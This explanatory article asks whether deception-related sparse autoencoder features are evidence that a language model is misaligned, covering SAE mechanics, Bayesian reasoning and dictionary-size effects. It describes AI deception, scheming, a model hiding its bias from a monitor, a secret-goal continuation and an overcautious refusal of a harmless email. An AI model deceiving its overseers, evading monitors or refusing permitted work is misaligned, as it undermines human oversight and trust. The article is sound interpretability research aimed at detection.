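# Deception-Related Sparse Autoencoder Features as Evidence of Misalignment

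## Sparse autoencoder features and misaligned dispositions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few components, called features. Each feature is a direction in the larger network's activity, and many features respond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in code, or a mood. Researchers use SAEs in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal activity as well as its answers.

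In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which described the results of applying sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. The researchers reported features for manipulation, secrecy, biding time and treacherous turns (cooperation that ends once betrayal becomes safe). They argued that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is, but that it is a reason to study when the features are active.

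The existence of a "deception" feature is plausibly no sign that a model is inclined to deceive, but other facts about the feature might be, such as what it responds to, how often it is active, and how it affects the model's output. Each needs its own assessment.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model adds its contribution to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues worked with the residual stream halfway through the model. People can seldom interpret a single number in the list. The working assumption is that the model represents concepts as directions, which are combinations of many numbers, and that it fits in far more directions than the list has entries by letting them overlap slightly. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions.

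It has two layers. The encoder takes the activity vector **x** and computes a strength for each of *F* features, where *F* is much larger than the number of entries in **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a learned set of weights for feature *i*, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activity from the strengths:

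$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature *i*, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large sample of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

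The squared distance measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the strength of each feature, so the solution with the lowest loss leaves most features at zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the rebuilt vector, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match.

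As a toy example, suppose the activity vector is (2.1, 0.6, 0.8) and the dictionary (the full set of features that one SAE has learned) has four features. Each feature's direction has length 1, the encoder weights equal the directions, every offset is −0.1, and the constant $\mathbf{c}$ is zero.

| Feature | Direction | Weights · activity, plus offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0 | 2.0 |
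| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.78 − 0.1 = −0.88 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |

Features 1 and 2 are active, and the rebuilt vector is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 0.54, 0.72). The squared error is 0.02. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 2.9 = 0.58, so the loss is 0.60. Strengths of 2.1 and 1.0 would rebuild the original vector perfectly, but the penalty alone would be 0.62, so training favors strengths that are slightly too low. Templeton and colleagues list this underestimate, which they call shrinkage, as a known weakness of their method. Some newer SAEs set the number of active features directly instead of using this penalty. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, used 64 active features out of a dictionary of 4,096.

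The loss contains no term for meaning. A label such as "secrecy" for feature 2 is a short description, usually written by another language model, of the texts on which feature 2 is strongest.

Templeton and colleagues trained three full-scale dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and the dictionaries' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the original activations. Up to 35 per cent of the variance may therefore lie outside the features, and a search through the dictionary would miss any information it carries.

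A feature is active at a token when its strength there is above zero, or above a threshold the researchers state. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or fixing the feature at a chosen strength, and seeing how the output changes. Ablation means setting a feature to zero where it would have been active to see what depended on it.

### The deception features reported in 2024

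"Deception feature" here means any feature whose label mentions deception, manipulation, concealment or secrecy, whatever the feature actually does. Templeton and colleagues described four such features in their main text and listed more in an appendix, where Claude wrote most of the labels.

| Label, lightly shortened | Dictionary |
|---|---|
| Influence and manipulation | 34 million |
| Treacherous turns; in the appendix, people exposing their true goals after a triggering event | 34 million |
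| Biding time, hiding strength | 34 million |
| Secrecy or discreetness | 1 million |
| References to entities that are deceived | 34 million |
| People fooling, tricking or deceiving others | 34 million |
| People or institutions misleading others | 34 million |
| Getting close to someone for an ulterior motive | 34 million |
| Seeming benign but being dangerous underneath | 1 million |
| People pretending to do things, or lying about what they have done | 34 million |
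| Betrayal and double-crossing | 1 million |

The list's boundaries are imprecise. The appendix puts betrayal under power-seeking, while its heading for deception and social manipulation also includes a feature for expressions of empathy and another for text that states an opinion. The table's eleven entries, out of many millions of features, came from a directed search of one model, not a full survey. The researchers mostly found features by writing prompts on a theme and seeing which features became active. They sometimes had Claude generate the prompts, for example stories of AIs that pretend to be good.

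Researchers still use SAEs to look for deception, with mixed results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared detectors that use SAE features with detectors that use raw activations from Google's Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE features gave no clear improvement.

### What a misaligned disposition is

People usually apply "misaligned" to goals. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as ASIS International quotes it, uses the word for AI systems whose goals conflict with what developers, users or society intend. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that claims about a language model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no settled fact to find.

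The standard example of a disposition in philosophy is fragility. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do something in given circumstances if it would do it if those circumstances arose. In a language model, a misaligned disposition is thus a stable tendency to act against the intentions of developers or users in some range of circumstances, including circumstances that have never occurred. An example is a tendency to deceive users when deception is advantageous. This definition involves no assumption about what the model "really" wants, and it covers trained reflexes as well as plans.

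A claim that a model is disposed to deceive must specify the range of circumstances in which it would do so. The word "deceptive", like "fragile", doesn't specify them. A more testable claim is that the model gives its developers a false account of its actions when a true one would lead them to retrain it. Dispositions also come in degrees, so two models may differ in how often they deceive or in how little pressure it takes.

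Recent work on AI behaviour has moved towards this way of measuring. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied the environments in which models acted, and found more unsanctioned behaviour when models faced conflicting goals or a threat to themselves. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a shift from asking models about their preferences to watching what they choose in detailed scenarios. Zare (2026) makes the philosophical case for this approach in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, arguing that outputs evaluators approve of cannot establish alignment by themselves, because alignment also depends on whether the tendencies behind those outputs survive disturbance, unfamiliar settings and changed incentives.

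The simple analysis of dispositions has well-known counterexamples, and two of them apply here. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile even though it would not break if struck, because the packing only masks its fragility. A filter on a model's output could mask a disposition to deceive in the same way. In the second counterexample, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but striking it would leave it in pieces because someone nearby hates the sound of styrofoam and tears up any dish he hears. Steering can similarly cause a behavior rather than reveal a disposition toward it. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the secrecy feature at five times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet planned to lie to the user, but it is unclear how much of that lie came from the model and how much from the steering.

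### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Deception" also needs a definition. Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Honest mistakes and hallucinations do not count. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), which used SAEs to look for deception features in the very small model DistilGPT-2, used a looser definition. It counted a deliberately false answer to a prompt that requires one as deception, so a model can qualify as deceptive just by following instructions.

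With the stricter sense in mind, there are four different things one might say about a model:

- It represents deception: its internal activity carries information about lying and misleading.
- It can deceive: in some setting it is able to produce and sustain a false belief in someone.
- It tends to deceive: it would do so across some range of circumstances.
- It is deceiving now, in this conversation.

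Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. "Actually lying" needs to be divided further into a standing tendency to lie and a single instance of lying, because the two require different evidence.

A model can represent deception without being able to carry it out. Smith and colleagues studied a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B, another Google model, frequently gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the plan. Its explanation shows that it could represent the deception, but telling the user made the deception fail. The researchers think it more likely that Gemma was reconciling a refusal with the demand for a letter than that it was trying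 to deceive anyone. They allow that it may have been unable to withhold the explanation. If so, this is a clear example of a model that can represent deception but cannot carry it out, at least in this setting.

Role-play suggests that a model can have the ability to deceive without the tendency to do so. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark for honesty in language models, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security incident at a store of classified documents. The President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. The model can evidently write a convincing lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed the scene was real. When they told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini. An assistant could perform like this on request and otherwise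 be honest with its users. Ability and tendency can also differ outside deception. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar abilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when they have different propensities, such as risk aversion.

A tendency can also be present when a model is not deceiving anyone. Suppose developers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, a design that Smith and colleagues discuss. The model tells Bob the truth, so anyone who inspects only Bob's conversations will find no deception, even though the model still has the tendency. Smith and colleagues would call its behaviour a conditioned response, more like an opossum playing dead than a plan to make Alice believe something, so strictly speaking the model tends to mislead rather than deceive. An inspector would face the same difficulty with a model that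 was really scheming and waiting for an opportunity to act.

The stronger of these claims do not always imply the weaker ones. A model may deceive once, under an unusual prompt, without tending to deceive. A model may even mislead systematically without representing deception, as a stick insect fools predators by its shape. Smith and colleagues describe a model whose training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to summarise the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed the bias. The model may have planned the concealment, or it may only have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people, in which case a deception feature need never have been active. The absence of such activity is therefore weak reassurance.

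### From a feature to a disposition

An argument from deception features to misalignment must connect the claim that a model represents deception to the claim that it tends to deceive. At each step, the useful measure of an observation is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation in a model disposed to deceive divided by its probability in one that is not. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way.

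Steps that look safe can fail. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took features that seemed to track reasoning, inserted a few associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning, and found that between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates became active anyway. Features that seem to track deception could have the same fault. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

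1. The dictionary contains deception features. This tells in favour of misalignment only if a well-behaved model would be less likely to have them, and any model trained on human writing has met a great many liars.
2. There are many of them, or more than in some other model. The count has to reflect the model and not the size of the dictionary, since a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several.
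3. Their labels are accurate, so that a feature called "secrecy" responds to secrecy and not to a few words that tend to accompany it.
4. They are active while the model is at work, and active because of what the model itself is doing, as opposed to what it is reading or discussing.
5. They play a causal role, so that deceptive behaviour depends on them at the strengths they reach without interference.
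6. That role belongs to a stable pattern, one that would lead the model to deceive its developers or users across some stated range of circumstances, including those in which nobody is checking.

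## Why a model without misaligned aims would still have deception features

Language models learn to predict text written by people, who often write about deception. A model trained this way will probably represent deception somewhere in its activations, whether or not it is disposed to deceive anyone.

### The argument from pretraining

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant. The argument that an aligned model would have deception features rests on three premises:

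1. To predict human text well, a model has to represent lies, betrayal and manipulation.
2. Post-training leaves most of these representations in place.
3. A large enough SAE tends to have features for concepts that are common in its training text.

It follows that aligned and misaligned models alike will have deception features, so finding one does little to tell them apart.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates why a model needs to represent deception with a short story that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed before its post-training. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model has to track what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A model could predict some text like this from surface patterns, but it would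 do worse wherever the plot depended on who knew what.

These representations seem to form early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for an "evil" direction, which covers harming and manipulating people, in copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in pretraining. They prompted each copy to write about an evil character and a harmless one, and took the difference between its average activity in the two cases. This produced a working direction after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Earlier copies either wrote incoherently or failed to express the character. Adding the early direction to the finished assistant's activity still made its answers more evil.

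The "evil" direction is broader than deception, and the researchers found it by prompting for it, without an SAE. But Marks and colleagues describe earlier work that broke a similar direction down into SAE features such as psychological manipulation and insults, and those features were active on pretraining text.

The OLMo-3 result also suggests that post-training leaves such representations in place. Marks and colleagues cite several other studies in which an SAE trained on a pretrained model worked well on the post-trained version. They caution that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those created by post-training, which would make reuse look more complete than it is. This has little effect on the pretraining argument, which requires only that old features survive, even if post-training adds many new ones.

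Templeton and colleagues found that their SAEs almost always had features for chemical elements that appeared often in the training text, and generally lacked them for elements that appeared rarely. Deception surely comes up more often than most chemical elements, although how common a concept must be to get its own feature depends on how many features the SAE has.

Which deception features an SAE learns also depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. A particular feature, such as one for betrayal by a business partner, might therefore appear in one dictionary and not in another. But "deception feature" is a broad category, and finding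 any one such feature in a dictionary is enough for someone to report that the model has deception features.

Some features with convincing labels may appear even in an untrained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had another model label the features, then tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activated each feature. In many settings, the scores were close to those for trained models.

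Heap and colleagues did not look for deception features, but their result suggests that a feature for the word "liar" could come from a random network, which has learned nothing and so has no disposition to deceive. The features from random networks were mostly simple, though, and tended to respond to one or a few tokens. The result is therefore a poor explanation for the more abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, many of which respond to the same idea in several languages and in images.

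If the pretraining argument is right, models with no sign of misalignment should have these features too. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* provides a small test. Its SAEs came from two ordinary assistants, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before the experimenters trained either model on harmful examples. The SAEs already contained features for villains and for gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement). Nobody has shown that these two assistants are aligned, but they are the kind of model people mean when they call a model well-behaved.

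### How far a feature should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *M* stand for "the model is misaligned" and *F* for "researchers found a deception feature in it". Then:

$$P(M \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(F \mid M)\,P(M) + P(F \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

The following numbers are invented, because nobody has a large collection of models whose alignment is known. Suppose that 5 per cent of models are misaligned, and that researchers would find a deception feature in 99 per cent of the misaligned models and 97 per cent of the aligned ones. Then:

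$$P(M \mid F) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.05}{0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.97 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.0495}{0.971} \approx 0.051$$

The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, so finding a deception feature raises the probability of misalignment from 5 per cent to about 5.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 models, 9,710 would have a deception feature, and only 495 of those would be misaligned.

Raising the 99 per cent would make almost no difference. Even if every misaligned model had a deception feature, the ratio would be 1 / 0.97 and the probability of misalignment would still be below 5.2 per cent. The result depends mainly on how common the feature is among aligned models. If only 10 per cent of them had one, finding it would raise the probability from 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. Someone who thinks the feature's existence is strong evidence of misalignment therefore has to explain why an aligned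 model would usually lack it.

Failing to find a deception feature is also no evidence about misalignment if most misses are accidents of the SAE, since they should then be about equally common in aligned and misaligned models. On the original numbers, a miss would lower the probability of misalignment to about 1.7 per cent, which makes it seem more informative than finding the feature. That result depends entirely on the assumption that researchers miss the feature in 3 per cent of aligned models and 1 per cent of misaligned ones.

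The ratio may not be exactly 1. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026) in which increasing the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly produced assistants that behaved worse. The same text would presumably help a model represent deceptive AIs, so the representation and the bad behaviour could share a cause. But ordinary pretraining text already describes many deceptive humans and AIs, so a model could have the features without any increase in such text.

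### Anthropic's position

Templeton and colleagues think the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's estimate of the danger, which in Bayesian terms amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 1. They write that the features' existence does, at a minimum, compel "study of when these features activate". They give two reasons for not being surprised by the features. The first is that the pretraining data must have included countless stories of people betraying each other, of sycophantic yes-men and of killer robots. The second is that people already knew models could behave in these ways, either without adequate safety training or after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around that training). This second reason would hold even if the features were good evidence that a model can lie, because someone who had already seen it lie would learn little from them.

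The researchers found it interesting that they could identify such features at scale and intervene on them. They also say their work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

This does not show that Claude 3 Sonnet was safe. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probability of misalignment unchanged, whether it started at 5 per cent or 60 per cent. Anthropic made the point less formally in its summary of the research, writing that the presence of a feature for sycophantic praise means only that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it will be. Even the claim that it could be rests on more than the feature's existence, since the researchers had also produced sycophantic answers by steering the model.

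Anyone can look for the same features in open models such as Llama and Qwen, so the argument doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see its models.

### Why honest behaviour needs the concept

An aligned model would probably have deception features even if none were left over from pretraining, because it would have a use for them. Anthropic describes a feature that is active when Claude reads a scam email, and suggests that the feature helps the model recognise such emails and warn the user. An assistant with no concept of a scam would be less safe, because it could not give that warning or recognise when someone wanted help with a fraud.

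Refusals are another example. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to write an email asking someone to send the user money, it refused, saying that asking for money under false pretences is fraud. The request hadn't mentioned false pretences, so Claude was overcautious, but it needed some idea of deception to make that mistake. In another test, where the user asked how to make methamphetamine, the researchers estimated that the feature contributing most to the word "cannot" in the reply was a general feature for harm, which is also active on text about violence, abuse and credit-card theft.

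Safety training makes it more useful for a model to distinguish between kinds of dishonesty. For some narrow features, the likelihood ratio might even fall below 1. For example, a feature for subtle signs of fraud in an invoice could be more common in models that developers had carefully trained to protect users.

### Whether scheming requires a representation of deception

One objection is that a model can't scheme without representing deception. A deceptively aligned model pretends to be aligned during training while it has misaligned goals. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), most work on detecting such models assumes that they in some sense know that their true goals differ from their stated behaviour, and that this conflict leaves a trace in the residual stream. On that assumption, a deceptively aligned model must represent something like the difference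 between its true and stated goals, so a deception feature would be a sign that the model meets one of the requirements for scheming.

This is a good argument that the representation is necessary, but meeting a necessary condition can be very weak evidence. Only someone who can write could have forged a letter, but in a town where almost everyone can write, learning that a suspect can write barely makes him more suspicious. It would matter much more if only three people in the town could write. Similarly, a rich representation of deception would be surprising in a very small model, or in one trained only on chess games, and it would make a hypothesis that had looked impossible possible. In a large model trained on human text, nearly everyone would have expected the representation anyway.

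So the objection establishes that scheming remains possible, but this is not a reason to think it likely. Showing that a model has no representation of deception would be more informative, because it would rule out scheming. But an SAE cannot show this, because it can miss concepts that the model represents. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. They point out that a model can specify a concept by combining related features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. A model could represent deception through some combination of features for false statements, other people's beliefs and hidden motives, none of which need have a suspicious label.

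Ruling out scheming would not rule out misalignment either. A model could pursue a harmful goal without hiding it, and the model that learned to write biased loan summaries may produce them purely as a trained-in pattern.

### Features that are new, or about the model itself

The argument from pretraining applies only to features we would expect a pretrained model to have. If a deception feature were absent from the pretrained model and appeared after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), stories about human liars would no longer be enough to explain it, and aligned models might seldom have it. To use invented numbers again, if 30 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of aligned models had such a feature, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and finding the feature would raise the probability of misalignment from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

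However, establishing that a feature is new is hard. One method is to train a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models and so shows which features belong to only one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that some of the features that seemed new after chat training were artifacts of the method. With an improved crosscoder, it still found features specific to the chat model, including several for different triggers of refusal and one for false information. The false information feature could easily end up on a list of deception features, yet it came from ordinary chat training. A new feature is therefore stronger evidence of misalignment than an old one only if ordinary training would not usually produce it.

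Misalignment also does not seem to require new features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied models that began to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and traced much of the change to a "toxic persona" feature. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the bad examples seem to have strengthened an existing feature. The villain and gaslighting features in Llama and Qwen fit the same pattern. The SAEs in that experiment came from the original models, though, so they could not have contained a feature that only arose later. The results show that existing features can account for much of a misaligned model's behavior, but they leave open whether new ones also contribute.

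A feature for an assistant hiding something from its developers would be more worrying than one for a character hiding something from his wife, but a model could learn either from pretraining text, which includes many deceptive AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning for it with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model any such goal, and suggest that it was drawing on familiar portrayals of AI.

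Features about the model itself may also be rarer than this objection requires. Marks and colleagues report that language models use the same internal representations for the assistant as for other characters. If a model represents its own concealment the same way it represents anyone else's, its dictionary may contain no separate feature for its own. A misaligned model would then differ from an aligned one in when the shared feature is active.

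## How dictionary size and model size change the number of deception features

Finding one deception feature in a large model is close to no evidence of misalignment. Finding a hundred isn't necessarily more worrying than finding ten, because the number depends heavily on the SAE. Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and for the same model, a larger dictionary will usually have more features about deception, just as it will have more about cities and vegetables.

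### Three dictionaries for one model

Claude 3 Sonnet is a good test case for the effect of dictionary size, because Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their dictionaries on the same layer of the model. They called a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The number of live features can be calculated from the dictionary's size and the share of its features that were dead.

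| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Of three dictionaries trained on the same model, the smallest has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two narrower features instead, and the largest has eleven. This is called feature splitting, in which several specific features in a larger dictionary replace one general feature in a smaller one. The number of features on a topic can therefore grow with the dictionary even though the model hasn't changed.

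Deception features may have split in the same way. The largest dictionary has separate features for entities that are deceived, for people fooling others, and for people or institutions misleading others, which look like parts of one broader concept. This is a guess, since Templeton and colleagues did not trace these features back to the smaller dictionaries. Of the eleven deception features in the earlier table, eight come from the largest dictionary, three from the smallest and none from the middle one. That list came from a directed search, so these counts don't measure how the number of deception features grows with dictionary size.

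Larger dictionaries also have features for things the smaller ones missed. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, and the smallest has nothing similar there.

### When a concept gets its own feature

Templeton and colleagues studied which concepts have a feature at each dictionary size. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt that mentioned it, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A human rater then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

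A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency passed a threshold slightly below one over the number of alive features. With *N* alive features, the threshold is therefore roughly

$$f^{*} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

The threshold was about one appearance per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and about one per 12 million for the largest. It was similar in all four categories. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

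An invented example shows what this could mean for deception. Suppose we rank all the concepts that involve deception by how common they are, and the *r*-th commonest has a frequency of 0.00001/*r* per token. It gets a feature if

$$\frac{0.00001}{r} \geq \frac{1}{N}, \quad \text{or} \quad r \leq 0.00001 \times N$$

A dictionary with 1 million alive features has one for each of the ten most common deception concepts, while a dictionary with 12 million has one for each of the 120 most common. The model is the same in both cases, so its disposition to deceive is too. Even if misaligned models had 10 per cent more deception features than aligned ones in otherwise identical dictionaries, that would add only one feature to the smaller dictionary, whereas switching to the larger dictionary adds 110.

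Dividing by the number of alive features corrects for this here, giving ten deception features per million at both sizes, but only because the frequencies are inversely proportional to rank. If they were inversely proportional to the square of the rank, as in 0.00001/*r*², the two dictionaries would have three and ten deception features. The rate would drop from three per million to less than one per million, and the same model would look less deceptive with the larger dictionary.

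Applying the threshold to deception is an extrapolation. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts named by a single word with few other common meanings, and they estimated each concept's frequency by searching for that word. Even then, searching for "lead" produced false matches. Searching for "lie" would be worse, and it would also miss passages such as pages of a novel that are about deception but never use the word. There is no obvious way to count how often an idea like "hiding one's strength until the right moment" comes up in a body of text.

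Templeton and colleagues also could not tell whether the SAEs' training text or Claude's pretraining text determined the features, because the two were very similar. If it was the SAEs' text, researchers could find more deception features in the same model by training the SAE on more text about deception, such as spy novels.

### Why sparsity rewards splitting

A toy model from Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, shows why an SAE tends to split features when it has room to. Suppose a language model has one direction for lying and another for money, and each is either present or absent at a given token. An SAE with one feature for each can represent every combination, using both features when the text is about lying over money. If lying is present on a share $p_A$ of tokens, money on $p_B$, and both together on $p_{AB}$, the average number of active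 features is

$$p_A + p_B$$

An SAE with three features could instead have one for lying about money, one for lying about anything else, and one for money without any lying. It rebuilds the activity equally well, but it never needs more than one feature at a time, so the average falls to

$$p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

Suppose lying is present on 2 per cent of tokens, money on 5 per cent and both on 1 per cent. If a dictionary with one feature for each gains a third that fires in their place when both are present, the average number of active features per token falls from 0.07 to 0.06. The dictionary then has two features about lying instead of one.

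The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained with a penalty on how strongly features activate instead of how many activate, but the incentive is similar. If the directions for lying and money each have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty is 2λ for representing both with separate features, but only √2 × λ, or about 1.41λ, for using a single feature that points along their sum.

At the extreme, this leads to a dictionary with a separate entry for every activity vector the model ever produces, and only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that such a dictionary would be a very poor explanation, because specifying which entry is active takes so much information. They suggest choosing the SAE that gives the shortest total description of the activity at a given level of accuracy. In the toy model, this favours a separate feature for lying about money only if lying and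 money occur together often enough. The approach would give researchers a principled reason to stop at some dictionary size, but Ayonrinde and colleagues tested it only on images of handwritten digits.

### New features and refined ones

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is a finer division of what a smaller one already had. Using the small model GPT-2, it added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then rebuilt the model's activity more accurately, the added feature carried information it had lacked. If the reconstruction became less accurate, the dictionary was probably now representing the same thing twice.

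Leask and colleagues could mostly predict the outcome from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions agree and equals 1 when they are identical. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to help, so they counted those as new. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 features to 1,536, 657 features in the larger dictionary (about 43 per cent) were new. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only around 0.3. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, summarise the same research as finding that about one-third of features are new after a doubling.

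If deception features behave like the average feature, and a dictionary twice as large has 20 of them, seven to nine would be new. The rest would represent much the same information as the features in the smaller dictionary. So a larger dictionary reveals more about how a model represents deception, but the model already had those representations.

Some of the refined features combined several older ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E, among others. A feature for crooked accountants could similarly combine fraud and accountancy, and whether it counts as a deception feature would depend on which of the two the label emphasised.

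Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features. They studied only two language models, and their largest dictionary had 98,304 features, so the proportions they found could be quite different at the scale of Claude 3 Sonnet.

### How absorption hides deception features

A larger dictionary can also make some deception features harder to find. In feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to particular cases because more specific features respond to them instead. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

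A general feature for fraud could develop the same kind of gap. It might not activate on forged invoices because a feature labelled "invoices" also carries the information about fraud. Someone counting deception features by their labels would then leave out the "invoices" feature, and someone monitoring only the fraud feature would miss the forgery.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, using features for the first letter of a word. In one SAE, a single feature identified words starting with N about as well as two features did, but for L the second feature helped considerably, which suggests that the L feature had split. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at a time.

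These gaps may explain why *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that features in larger dictionaries are less sensitive on average, meaning they respond less consistently to text that fits them. The paper compared 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, with 65,000 to 1 million features. A dictionary with twice as many deception features may therefore detect much less than twice as much deception.

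### How much the count varies by chance

The random starting weights of an SAE also affect the count. Paulo and Belrose found the 30 per cent overlap mentioned earlier on Llama 3 8B, and a 42 per cent overlap on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, with dictionaries of about 32,000 features. The overlap fell as the dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

Leask and colleagues found much better agreement, with 94 per cent of features having a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size. The type of SAE probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found more agreement when they used the older kind, which penalises activation strength. Paulo and Belrose also used a stricter test, which required both the encoder and decoder directions to match.

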